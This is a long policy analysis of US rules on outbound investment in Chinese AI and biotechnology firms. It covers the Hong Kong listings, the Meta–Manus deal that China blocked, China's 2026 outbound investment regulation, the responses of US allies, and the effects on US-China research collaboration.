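Chinese AI companies still have far less money than their American rivals. OECD (2026) puts AI venture investment in 2025 at $194 billion for American companies and $13.9 billion for Chinese ones. Stanford University's AI Index, cited by Bamboo Works, uses a broader measure of private investment and finds a 23-fold difference. It also finds that the gap between the two countries' best models was only 2.7% in March 2026. A shortage of private money may therefore not be holding Chinese developers back, or the figures may miss much of their funding, such as state support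 and Alibaba's spending on its own models. In both cases, removing a few hundred million dollars of American investment would make little difference to the leading companies.

### Hong Kong listings and passive money

Four Chinese AI and chip companies listed in Hong Kong within eight days in January 2026 and raised $2.4 billion between them. Tng and George give the details:

| Company | What it makes | Listing date | Amount raised | Value at listing |
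|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biren Technology | AI processors | 2 January | $792 million | $6.7 billion |
| Zhipu | AI models | 8 January | $559 million | $6.6 billion |
| Iluvatar CoreX | AI processors | 8 January | $473 million | $4.3 billion |
| MiniMax | AI models | 9 January | $619 million | $6.6 billion |

The current rule exempts publicly traded securities. Because Zhipu was on the Entity List, an American fund could not have bought a private stake in the company in December 2025, but it could buy Zhipu's shares in Hong Kong once they were trading. The COINS Act's exceptions also include stock market listings, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the proposed rule would keep an exemption for stock purchases. PitchBook does not say how much of the $2.4 billion came from Americans.

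Critics can argue that such exceptions weaken the rules. When a company sells new shares, it can spend the buyers' money on chips and engineers. If an American buys existing shares from another investor, the company receives nothing directly, but a higher share price lets it raise money later by selling fewer shares. American demand also helps early Chinese backers sell at a profit, and they can then finance new start-ups. This indirect help could matter because difficulty selling stakes profitably was one cause of the venture slump.

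The reply is that passive money brings few intangible benefits. The US Treasury used this reasoning in 2024 when it exempted certain banks that receive shares after a borrower defaults. It acknowledged that control does not always bring intangible benefits, but judged that greater control makes them more likely.

The evidence on substitution supports the exceptions for listed shares. Anyone in Hong Kong can buy shares in a company listed there, so other investors can easily replace American cash. If American funds bring anything scarce, it is advice and contacts, and the rules are right to focus on those. Officials can therefore say that the rules keep some American expertise from Chinese companies, but with these exceptions the rules deny those companies American capital only in private deals.

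The benefit of an American investor's reputation is harder to restrict. Companies that list in Hong Kong often sign up "cornerstone" investors, who agree to buy a block of shares before the offering and are named in the prospectus. A well-known American fund might reassure other buyers this way without meeting the company's managers. The exception depends mainly on whether the securities are publicly traded and what rights the investor gets, and neither test accounts for the value of the investor's name.

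### What a proper test would require

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the 2023 order or the current rule on Chinese start-ups. The trade-war research covers an earlier shock, and the investment totals have no comparison group.

Research on inbound investment offers a possible method. *Shielding or Stifling* (2025) examines acquisitions that CFIUS blocked between 2008 and 2017. It compares start-ups before and after news of the first blocked deal in their sector, using sectors that had not yet had one as a control. Start-ups in the affected sectors produced about 18% fewer patented innovations, and the effect lasted around three years. The finding concerns American companies, so the number cannot be applied to China, but it suggests that losing potential investors can hurt start-ups that never had a deal blocked.

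A similar study of the outbound rules would need four groups of Chinese start-ups. Here is a hypothetical example of the average amount each company raises in a year, from investors of any nationality:

| Group | Before the rules | After the rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered technology, had an American investor | $20 million | $11 million | −$9 million |
| Covered technology, no American investor | $12 million | $8 million | −$4 million |
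| Other technology, had an American investor | $18 million | $14 million | −$4 million |
| Other technology, no American investor | $10 million | $8 million | −$2 million |

In the covered technologies, companies with an American investor lost $5 million more than the others. In other technologies, they lost $2 million more, which reflects the general American retreat from China. The remaining $3 million is the estimated effect of the rules:

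(−9 + 4) − (−4 + 2) = −3

The estimate already accounts for substitution because it includes money from every source. To test for lost expertise, researchers could measure patents, senior hires, foreign customers or the time a company takes to release a product, instead of the amount raised.

The design has two main weaknesses. Investors had years of warning about the outbound rules, whereas CFIUS decisions usually surprise the market, so the "before" period would have to start before investors began leaving in anticipation. The chip export controls of 2022 and 2023 also hit many of the same companies, which would distort the result if American-backed start-ups were hurt more than others, for example because they relied more on Nvidia chips.

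Biotechnology could provide a cleaner test than AI because chip controls affect it much less. If the Treasury adopts the proposed ban, researchers could follow Chinese drug start-ups before and after it. They should begin collecting data now, since investors are already redesigning deals in response to the draft.

### What the rules cost American investors

The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Notifications* estimates that complying with the current rule would cost a modest $3.5 million to $8.3 million a year. It assumes that about 180 investors would file a total of 318 reports a year, each taking 50 to 90 hours at $221 to $290 an hour for lawyers and staff. At the actual rate of about 57 notifications a year, the same assumptions imply a cost of only $0.6 million to $1.5 million.

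The government expected to spend a similar amount itself: $4 million to $8 million to build the computer systems, $2 million to $3 million to maintain them, and less than $2 million on staff in the 2025 fiscal year. It expected staff costs to continue after that.

The estimate for investors is almost certainly too low, because it multiplies the hours per report by the number of reports. A fund may check thirty companies, find that the rule covers none of them, and file nothing, so its legal bill would not appear in the total. Four commenters brought up the cost of such checks in 2024, and the Treasury answered that investors examine companies before buying them anyway. Investors do examine a company's accounts and ownership, but few would otherwise calculate how much computing power was used to train a model.

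The proposed rule would remove that calculation and most AI reports, but investors would have to check whether a company develops any AI, carries out any of the listed biotechnology activities or is under informal Chinese control. WilmerHale expects compliance obligations to grow for investors, funds and financial institutions with exposure to China.

Lost returns could be much larger than legal fees. MiniMax was worth $2.55 billion after a funding round in March 2024 and $6.56 billion when it listed 22 months later, including the $619 million it had just raised. An investor in the earlier round could have slightly more than doubled their money on paper, or somewhat less if MiniMax issued other shares in between. Moonshot AI's valuation rose from $2.5 billion to $10 billion over roughly the same period.

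But these are two of the winners, and many Chinese start-ups have left their investors waiting years for an exit. The rules cost Americans the difference between what they would have earned in China and what they earn elsewhere. American companies attracted about three-quarters of the world's AI venture investment in 2025, so a fund barred from Chinese AI has plenty of alternatives. Specialists in the Chinese market are likely to lose the most, along with biotechnology investors, because some of the drugs those investors want are available only from Chinese companies.

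Commenters also warned the Treasury that Americans would lose deals to foreign rivals. A founder choosing between two funds may prefer the one that can sign without weeks of legal checks. American limited partners have a related problem because they must ask foreign funds for information and promises that other investors do not need. The Treasury acknowledged that the rule imposes costs and said it would work with allies to keep foreign capital from replacing American investment. Rhodium Group describes similar worries about the proposed rule, including that it would make Americans a liability to the foreign companies that employ them.

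Investors also lose information, and the US government may too. An American director of a Chinese AI company sees its accounts, hiring plans and unreleased products. Once she leaves the board, she has to rely on what the company publishes. The Treasury designed the current rule's reports partly to reveal trends in particular technologies, but a report filed at the time of a deal can't replace what an investor learns over years of contact with a company.

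## How China and US allies have responded

The US rules apply to American investors, so other governments strongly influence what happens to a company after those investors leave. China has tightened its controls on which AI companies Chinese founders may sell to foreigners and what technology they may take abroad. US allies have mostly studied the issue without imposing their own bans.

### The Manus case

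Manus is an AI agent that can do tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It launched Manus in March 2025, and demand for invitations soon far exceeded supply. That spring, the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, according to 毕's *136亿！曝腾讯牵头赎回Manus* (2026).

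In May 2025, the news site Semafor reported that the Treasury was examining Benchmark's ties to Manus, a company with Chinese offices and an AI product. The current rule had been in force for four months, but according to Rhodium Group, the Treasury struggled to justify its review after Manus moved its legal home to Singapore.

The move alone should not have cleared the investment, because the current rule judges a deal by the facts at the time. The product may also have made the rule difficult to apply, since a company that only builds on another firm's unaltered model does not develop an AI system under the current rule. The Treasury has announced no penalty against Benchmark.

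Manus rebranded itself as a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China. On 29 December Meta bought it for about $2 billion. Chinese regulators began looking into the sale almost immediately. In March 2026 the authorities barred two of the co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026).

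In a one-line statement on 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) describes the order as unexpected and links it to apparent concern about the transfer of advanced technology. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) reports that analysts thought the order could set a precedent.

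The order came from the office that reviews foreign investment in China, roughly the Chinese counterpart of CFIUS. China therefore treated a Californian company's purchase of a Singapore company as an investment in China, probably because of what Manus had built there before it moved. Beijing gave the parties several weeks to restore the company's Chinese assets to their original state, according to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*.

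It was not clear how Meta could do this four months after the purchase (Gordon, 2026, *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*). In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to phase out the product (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). The founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back.

A group of early investors, including Tencent, the Chinese fund ZhenFund and HSG, the former Chinese arm of Sequoia, then planned to buy Manus for the $2 billion Meta had paid. Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By July the plan was for Manus to stay in Singapore, with Tencent as the largest buyer but a minority shareholder. Benchmark would not take part.

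In August Manus announced that it would operate independently again, as China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reports. Manus told some users to back up their data because it would delete anything they had created since the day Meta bought the company.

The planned price would have returned Meta's money but not the growth in between. Manus was earning about $100 million a year when Meta bought it and $400 million to $500 million by July, so Meta paid 20 times annual revenue and would have sold for four or five times. (One person familiar with the talks doubted that the growth would last outside Meta.)

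The Treasury objected to a deal that sent American money and advice to a Chinese developer, while Beijing objected to one that let an American company, Meta, acquire what Chinese engineers had made. The American rules might have allowed Meta's purchase, since they currently exempt a complete buyout if the company is no longer Chinese afterwards.

#### What the proposed rule would change

The proposed rule could prevent what Rhodium calls a "Manus 2.0" because it covers agent software and tests where a company does most of its work and who can direct its management.

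In the spring of 2025, Manus would probably have counted as Chinese based on where its staff worked, because it had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. By December, after the layoffs, control of its management would have mattered more. If its founders were still Chinese citizens and still ran the company, American funds could not have invested in it, even if all its engineers worked in Singapore.

If Tencent and other Chinese investors ended up with at least half of Manus, the company would count as Chinese under the current rule as well. Beijing's order may therefore do more than the Treasury's inquiry did to keep American investors out of Manus.

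### China's rules on outbound investment

Two months after the Manus order, China tightened control over deals in the other direction. The State Council's Regulation on Outbound Investment took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the government's own announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026). (Some press summaries give 1 June, which is the day the government announced it.)

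The regulation came almost four months before the Treasury's proposal, so it was not a reply to it. Some observers suspect a link to the Manus case, but the official documents do not mention it, according to Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*. The State Council had already put the regulation on its agenda for 2025, so the Manus case cannot have prompted it, though the case may have affected the final text. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that advises companies on trade controls, also mentions the Dutch government's seizure of the chipmaker Nexperia as part of the background.

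#### Who enforces them and what they cover

China has supervised outbound investment for decades, at first mainly to conserve foreign currency. Three agencies share the work today:

- The NDRC examines the project, including whether its sector or destination is sensitive.
- The commerce ministry examines the investor and the business arrangement abroad.
- The foreign exchange regulator oversees the movement of money, largely through the banks.

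China's new regulation on outbound investment keeps the existing system of approvals and filings and makes national security review a separate regime, according to CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities* (2026). The NDRC and the commerce ministry will jointly lead the reviews, case by case, according to Haynes Boone's *China’s first overarching outbound investment regulation* (2026). In June, Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the government had not yet specified the scope, procedure and thresholds. Until it does, a company cannot tell from the text how large or sensitive a deal must be to need a review.

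The regulation applies to companies, other organisations and residents in China. It probably covers the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), though officials have not said so. Investments can include assets, loans and guarantees as well as shares.

Article 13 is the part most relevant to AI. It prohibits investors from transferring technology that China bans from export, and requires permission for technology whose export China restricts. The same limits apply to transferring technology by sending technical staff abroad, organising work there, giving remote guidance or arranging training. A company that keeps its source code in Beijing but sends the engineers who wrote it to Singapore could break the rule.

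The American programme is based on a similar belief that people carry valuable knowledge with them. But its rules restrict help only when the help comes with an investment, whereas Article 13 restricts the transfer of knowledge directly, much as American export controls do.

| | Chinese regulation | Current US rule | Proposed US rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 July 2026 | In force since 2 January 2025 | Draft |
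| Main concern | Technology, data and skilled staff leaving China | American money and help reaching Chinese developers | The same, in more sectors and countries |
| Destinations | All foreign countries | China, with Hong Kong and Macau | Those places, plus Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| Who decides on a sensitive deal | Officials, case by case | The investor, by applying the rule | The investor, by applying the rule |
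| Maximum fine | 10% of the investment | $377,700 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater | Largely unchanged under the COINS Act |

China's fines are lower than those in the US. For a prohibited $10 million investment, a Chinese investor could owe at most $1 million, and only after refusing an order to stop. An American investor could owe $20 million under the current US rule. But Chinese officials can also confiscate the gains, force a sale and refuse the investor's applications for up to three years. The authorities also have stronger ways to apply pressure than fines, as they showed with the founders of Manus.

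#### A company caught between the two systems

The regulation also makes it harder for a Chinese start-up to follow Manus abroad. Morrison Foerster's *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026) warns that Beijing may review deals and reorganisations that could affect Chinese security even if they take place entirely offshore, wherever the companies are incorporated. The law firm expects trouble for "offshore washing", in which a company with Chinese roots uses foreign entities to raise money, move its staff and assets, and eventually sell itself.

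Suppose a founder in Hangzhou has built a model that controls warehouse robots and wants American investors. If she sets up a parent company in Singapore but leaves her engineers in Hangzhou, the proposed American rule would still treat the business as Chinese. If she moves the engineers and software too, she may need Beijing's permission to transfer the technology, and Chinese officials could review the whole reorganisation. Even if they approve the move, the proposed rule might still cover the company because a Chinese citizen runs it.

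Few founders could satisfy both governments. Those who cannot will presumably turn to Chinese investors or to foreigners who are not American.

The Chinese regulation could also limit foreigners' choices. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expects it to reduce European access to Chinese AI expertise, though Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics says it is aimed mainly at Chinese companies and investors. China Money Network reports both views.

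### Beijing's response to the proposed rule

The Chinese commerce ministry objected to the Treasury's proposal on 24 October, two days after its release. It said the Treasury had "discriminatorily" widened its restrictions and would damage economic ties, according to AsiaOne's *China urges US to halt proposed expansion of outbound investment curbs* (2026). It also said the proposal went against the consensus between the two presidents, who had met twice in six months. The Treasury answers the charge of discrimination by saying its measures do not cover only China. The proposed rule does cover four other countries, but sanctions already keep nearly all American investment out of them.

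The ministry reserved the right to take countermeasures but did not name any, and it did not withdraw from any part of the trade truce. Rhodium describes the truce as already shaky and sees the proposal as a sign that competition over technology will limit Trump's deal-making with Beijing. A later confrontation seems more likely than an immediate one, because the Treasury can still narrow the rule before the March deadline and Beijing has more to gain by pressing for changes first.

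If China does retaliate, it could use Article 24 of the outbound regulation, which lets the government respond to "discriminatory" foreign restrictions on investment and sanction people who helped to write or carry them out. The stated purpose is to protect Chinese investors and interests abroad, which doesn't quite match a ban on American investment in China, but the wording is loose enough that the government could apply it to one.

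Article 25 could affect private companies more. It covers any foreign organisation that breaks off normal dealings with a Chinese company in violation of "normal market transaction principles". An American fund might meet that description if it abandoned a signed deal in Shenzhen to comply with the final Treasury rule. So might a German fund that dropped such a deal to protect its American partners. Chinese officials could then bar the fund from investing in China or bar its staff from entering the country.

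The Chinese government calls these powers defensive. James Zimmerman, who chairs the American Chamber of Commerce in China, thinks it is too early to predict that foreign companies will significantly change their relationships with Chinese partners. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, is more worried about how much discretion Chinese officials have.

### What US allies have done

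In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that EU member states review their companies' investments abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, the same three sectors as the current American rule. The review covers deals made since 1 January 2021, according to CDE Almería's *Commission calls on Member States to review outbound investments*. It includes joint ventures, venture capital and investments made through companies in third countries.

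The Commission's recommendation asks member states to review outbound investments but does not ban any. It is "country-neutral", according to Plesner's *European Commission calls on Member States to review outbound investments*, so it treats a French fund's stake in a Californian chip designer the same as a stake in a Shanghai rival. The Commission wanted to find out what risks existed before deciding whether to act, which is close to what Weinstein and Luong recommended to Washington in 2023.

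EU member states sent interim reports in July 2025, and their full reports were due by 30 June 2026. The Commission is supposed to use these reports to decide whether a common policy is needed. In its 2026 review, Dechert found no details of any EU-wide mechanism.

The EU has moved slowly on outbound investment partly because of disagreement over who has the power to act. Dechert says investment policy remains mainly with the member states. But trade policy belongs exclusively to the EU, so it is unclear whether a member state may pass its own law on outbound investment, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU Commission's New Outbound Investment Recommendation* (2025). The EU has moved faster on inbound investment. A new regulation on screening foreign investment entered into force on 16 July 2026, according to Romania Insider's *The European Union strengthens FDI screening*.

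The United Kingdom and Japan accepted the general idea early. In May 2023 they and the other G7 countries agreed that measures on outbound investment "could be important" alongside export controls and inbound screening. But when the current American rule took effect in January 2025, neither they nor South Korea had a comparable ban:

- **United Kingdom.** The National Security and Investment Act lets ministers review some deals abroad, for example when a British company puts sensitive intellectual property into a foreign joint venture. This resembles the provision that the US Congress dropped in 2018. It would not normally cover a London fund that put only cash and advice into a start-up in Shenzhen.
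- **Japan.** The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires advance notice of outbound investment in a few industries, such as weapons manufacturing, but not in AI.
- **South Korea.** The government controls exports of "national core technologies", including some used in chipmaking. The controls follow the technology and not the money. Samsung and SK Hynix both have large chip factories in China, so a ban on expanding existing operations, like the American one, would be costly for Korea.

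The US Congress wants these countries to go further. According to Skadden, the COINS Act, like Biden's executive order, encourages federal agencies to work with allies on similar programmes. The Act gives the agencies nothing to offer allies in return. Rhodium expects the administration to pressure them instead, through recent trade agreements that contain broad promises to align investment screening and export controls.

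### The uneven playing field

Under either US rule, European and Japanese companies can still make deals that Americans can't, unless an American controls the company or directs the deal. Suppose a start-up in Suzhou has a promising antibody and wants $50 million. Under the proposed rule, a Boston fund would have to decline, but a drugmaker in Basel could invest, take a board seat and negotiate the first right to sell the drug in Europe and America. The start-up would lose little, while the Boston fund would miss out on the profit, information and influence.

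According to Rhodium, the Treasury itself worries about this in biotechnology, where large European drugmakers compete directly with American ones for Chinese discoveries.

The argument is weaker for AI. According to the Georgetown researchers' figures for 2015 to 2021, investors from outside China could have taken part in only about 150 of the deals that didn't involve Americans. Most of the money that replaces American investment in Chinese AI is therefore likely to be Chinese, and no agreement with the EU or Japan can stop it. The buyers who came forward to replace Meta in the Manus case were also mainly Chinese.

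An allied investment ban would restrict Chinese companies' access to expertise more than their access to money. A Chinese state fund can match a Swiss drugmaker's $50 million, but it lacks the drugmaker's experience running trials for European regulators. If no American, European or Japanese investors would fund it, a Suzhou start-up would have few places left to get help with those trials.

China's own rules also reduce the difference between American and other foreign buyers, because they apply to both. An order like the one against Meta could also stop a French company from buying a startup like Manus, and Article 13 limits what Chinese engineers may teach a German partner. European companies can still buy minority stakes, but Beijing may keep them from obtaining the technology that would make those stakes valuable.

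#### Acting alone or waiting for partners

The first argument for acting alone is timing. The Commission's review began in January 2025, and almost two years later the EU still has no mechanism. If the United States had waited for the EU, American funds could have kept advising Chinese chipmakers. If Luong is right that a name like Intel Capital's attracts other investors, Americans also provide a disproportionate share of the help that officials worry about most. A unilateral rule can restrict much of that help even if Europeans keep investing.

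Supporters can also cite chip controls as a precedent. The United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan followed with their own controls in 2023. The precedent is only partly relevant to investment limits, because dozens of countries have investors with $50 million to spend. The most advanced chipmaking tools come from a few companies in those three countries, so their governments could agree to cut off most of the supply.

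The case for waiting is that a unilateral ban harms Americans immediately, while many of its benefits depend on other governments. Americans lose deals to rivals, foreign firms may avoid hiring them, and China can aim its countermeasures at them alone. Partners could also help with enforcement, since their company registers and tax records would show who owns a holding company in Luxembourg or Singapore. The Treasury could use this help, as Skadden reports that the department requested less than $10 million for the programme, a fraction of what Congress had authorised, with authority to hire seven people.

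Waiting for every partner would let the slowest one block action, so this argument is stronger when it is about scope. The current rule covers the technologies that the EU chose to study, and a European government could adopt a similar rule without banning investment in Chinese carmakers or insulin producers.

The proposed rule would make agreement with allies harder, because they would have to accept a ban on investment in all Chinese AI developers and most Chinese drug companies, which would hurt some of their own largest companies. The Treasury could limit its bans to technologies that allies are likely to restrict too, and require only reports on investments in the rest until allies are ready to join. This would have little downside in AI, where few other foreign investors are competing for the deals. In biotechnology, it would keep the deals from going to European drugmakers.

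## Whether the rules protect or split research

Critics of the programme warn that it will split the "research ecosystem" that American and Chinese scientists share. In AI and biotechnology, this loose term covers at least five things: joint papers, the movement of scientists between countries, companies' overseas laboratories, shared models and data, and the transfer of drug candidates from the companies that discover them to those that test and sell them. The investment rules affect some of these much more than others.

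| Part of the ecosystem | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Joint papers by university scientists | Not covered | Not covered |
| A scientist's move to a job in the other country | Not covered | Not covered, but foreign firms may avoid hiring Americans |
| An American company's new AI laboratory in Beijing | Notifiable or prohibited if its systems meet the current tests | Prohibited |
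| Downloading an open model | Not covered | Not covered |
| A plain licence for a Chinese drug | Not covered | Generally not covered |
| A private stake in the company that discovered the drug | Not covered unless the company works in a listed technology | Prohibited |

The direct effects fall on company laboratories and, under the proposed rule, on drug deals that include equity or a joint venture. When the Treasury first asked for comments on the programme, in August 2023, it said it did not intend to cover research collaborations between universities.

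The rules could still deter research that they do not cover. Suppose a start-up in Suzhou invites a cancer specialist at a Texas university to advise it in return for shares, and to write a paper with its scientists. Neither rule covers the paper, but the proposed rule might prohibit her from taking the shares, since the exception for pay is meant for employees. If her university's lawyers cannot tell what the rules prohibit, they may advise her to decline both invitations.

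Policies other than the investment rules restrict some of the same research more directly. In April 2025, for example, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, cut off Chinese institutions from its controlled databases of genetic and health records.

### The fragmentation argument

The critics' argument has four premises:

1. Scientists in these fields share research across borders.
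2. Investment ties carry part of that sharing.
3. The rules cut those ties.
4. The loss to American and world research is greater than the gain in security.

*China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli et al., 2024) analysed about 5 million AI papers and 350,000 scientists. It found that collaborations between the two countries had grown since 2000 but were still relatively rare. The joint papers had more impact than similar papers without such a partnership, though this may be because strong scientists are more likely to find partners abroad.

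Growth in US-China AI collaboration had slowed well before the programme existed. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* counted about four times as many collaborations in 2021 as in 2010, but only 2.1% more than in 2020, the smallest annual rise of the period. But the data company Digital Science reported in 2025 that China was the United States' top partner in AI research, and that China relied less on foreign partners than the United States, Britain or the EU did.

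The second premise is weaker because venture investors rarely write papers and most scientific ties come from universities. AlShebli and colleagues found that scientists who moved between the two countries often kept working with colleagues in the country they had left. A former student who returns to Shanghai can keep writing papers with her old supervisor in Michigan whether or not Americans invest in Chinese companies. Investment matters more when research takes place inside companies, as much of it does in both fields.

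On the third premise, defenders of the rules can point out that American venture investment in China had fallen by more than 90% before the current rule took effect. American companies were also closing laboratories there for other reasons. IBM, for example, announced in August 2024 that it would shut its Chinese research and development operations. The rules may prevent such ties from returning, but they did not cause most of the losses so far.

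The fourth premise requires comparing the rules' security gain with their research loss, which nobody can yet do. The gain depends on how much help the rules deny to Chinese developers, and the loss depends on discoveries that scientists will never make because of the rules. Critics often treat the security gain as negligible and the research loss as large, while supporters do the reverse.

*Washington's proposed new China curbs could deal costly blow for U.S. businesses*, a 2026 commentary by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, argues that pandemics, cancer and infectious diseases all demand pooled data, shared clinical trial networks and the movement of talent. That may be right, but the proposed rule would not restrict most such cooperation. An American hospital and a Chinese one could still compare their patients' results, if privacy and data rules allowed it.

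### What earlier restrictions did to scientists

The best evidence that restrictions can damage research comes from investigations of scientists, not from limits on investment. In 2018 the NIH began asking universities about researchers who might have hidden foreign funding or jobs, and the Justice Department launched its China Initiative to stop economic espionage. Under the initiative, prosecutors also charged academics over undisclosed ties to China. The department ended it in 2022.

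In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Jia and colleagues studied more than 113,000 American life scientists, using publications from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had worked with Chinese partners with those whose foreign partners were elsewhere. After the NIH investigations began, those with Chinese partners became less productive relative to the others, especially when the measure took account of citations. The effect was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and on Chinese partners.

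Comparing the two groups is better than just counting joint papers, because both had foreign partners and faced many of the same pressures. The main weakness is that the pandemic overlapped with the last two years of data and may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn et al., 2024) looked at political tension more broadly, comparing the careers and publications of ethnically Chinese scientists with those of others before and after US-China relations worsened.

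| What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|
| Ethnically Chinese students' choice of an American doctoral programme, 2016–2019 | 16% less likely |
| Staying in the United States after the doctorate | 4% less likely |
| Chinese scientists' citations of American work | Sharp fall |
| American scientists' citations of Chinese work | No similar fall |
| Output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States | 2–6% lower |
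| Average output of scientists in China | No clear effect |

Many of the students who stayed away from the United States went to other English-speaking countries, so the United States lost some of their work but science as a whole did not. The measurable loss of output in the last two rows was on the American side, which is awkward for supporters of restrictions.

*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), by Aghion and colleagues, gives supporters better evidence. It found that after the China Initiative began, Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans published papers of lower average quality. The decline was greatest for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated. The two findings are compatible, because a loss among the best-connected scientists may not show up in a national average. The study is some evidence that cutting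 ties can slow a rival's science.

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) suggests how the damage occurs. It surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin at American universities. About 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had held federal grants said they now avoided applying for them. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, so the true percentages could be lower. But the researchers also traced authors' addresses across more than 200 million papers and found a steady rise in the number of Chinese-origin scientists moving from the United States to China.

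Chen (2026) notes in *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* that the number of Chinese students in the United States has also fallen. The Institute of International Education counted about 373,000 in 2019–20 and about 266,000 in 2024–25. The pandemic, visa policy and better universities in China all contributed.

#### How far this evidence carries over

Scientists under investigation risk losing their jobs, grants and sometimes their freedom. The investment rules expose investors to fines, and most scientists will never make a covered investment. The 2–6% loss of output associated with investigations is therefore not a reliable estimate of the investment programme's effect on research. It is probably larger than the direct effect on university research, which should be close to zero.

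The studies are more useful as a warning about vague rules. Many scientists who changed their behaviour after 2018 had done nothing that officials would have prosecuted. A company lawyer who cannot tell what "direction or control" means may be similarly cautious and advise against contact that the proposed rule would permit. Company scientists and the academics who advise them are most likely to be affected.

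Two other proposals would restrict university science much more than the investment rules do. Members of Congress introduced one of them, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, in May 2026. According to Science and Technology Daily's *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), it would bar researchers from using federal funds to work with blacklisted Chinese institutions or individuals. The ban would cover co-authored papers, shared data, exchanges and joint supervision of students.

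Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment has barred scientists from using NASA money for bilateral projects with China. The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would effectively extend that ban to every federal agency, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), an account of Washington Post reporting in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The government had received nearly half a million comments by August. About 88% of the 50,000 the Post analysed were negative. Congress had delayed the rule from October, and as of August it was due to take effect in December.

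*Science in the crosshairs* (Peng, 2026) had already described a "historic low in scientific collaboration" in July, three months before the Treasury's proposal. If joint papers fall further in 2027, the funding rules will be a more likely cause than the investment rules. Researchers could try to separate the two effects by comparing company scientists, whom the investment rules affect more, with university scientists who rely on federal grants.

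### Artificial intelligence

Americans can get much of the most useful Chinese AI research without investing in Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Zhipu publish the weights of leading models, along with papers describing how they built them. American engineers can download, test and change these models and use them in products without the companies' help.

Ideas also reach China through open releases. DeepSeek built some of its smaller reasoning models by training Meta's open Llama models on examples prepared with its own R1 model. This required no investment from Meta, so an investment ban would not have prevented it.

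A published model leaves out some of what its developers know, such as which experiments failed, how they fixed an unstable training run or how they selected their data. People learn these things by working together, so company laboratories are the part of AI research most exposed to the rules.

Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing shows what American labs in China can contribute to research and why they worry officials. In 2015 four of its researchers, Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, published ResNet, a neural network design. Earlier networks had become harder to train as engineers added layers. ResNet added shortcuts that let signals skip some layers, which made it practical to train networks more than a hundred layers deep. Developers around the world adopted the idea, and the paper became one of the most cited of the century.

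Kaiming He then moved to Facebook's research laboratory in the United States. Sun and Zhang joined Megvii, a facial-recognition company that later earned most of its revenue from Chinese surveillance projects. An American company's laboratory had therefore helped produce an advance that everyone could use, and had trained two researchers who later worked for a surveillance supplier.

The proposed rule would prohibit an American company from opening a similar AI laboratory in Beijing today. The ban would apply even if the laboratory published all its findings, because the current definition of developing an AI system includes the research stage. The Treasury may keep that definition.

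The loss from such a ban is probably smaller than it would have been in 2015. Chinese researchers now have well-funded employers at home and can publish influential work without an American company. A 2025 Hoover Institution study of researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had never left China to study or work, while about a quarter had worked or studied at an American institution.

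Chinese scientists remain important to American AI, however. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth, 47% had earned their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, while 42% worked in the United States. The investment rules do not restrict Chinese researchers' employment in the United States, but an American policy that made them feel unwelcome could do more harm than a ban on new laboratories in Beijing.

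The critics' case in AI therefore rests mainly on company laboratories and deterrence. It would be stronger if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, because partnerships and investments would then be one of the few ways for Americans to learn about those models.

### Biotechnology

A drug is much harder to share than an AI model. An American company that reads a Chinese paper about a promising antibody cannot simply start selling it. The discoverer usually holds patents, and the buyer also needs the cells that make the antibody, the manufacturing instructions and the safety data. Regulators also require trials, which can take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies use licences, equity and joint development agreements to divide these costs and decide who owns the results.

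China has quickly become a major source of these drugs. Its companies accounted for none of the world's licensing deals of at least $50 million in 2020, but 48% of them in 2025. The data company DealForma put their share of such deals by big drugmakers at nearly 30% in 2024. These figures count deals, so they do not measure what share of the drugs in American pharmacies will eventually come from China.

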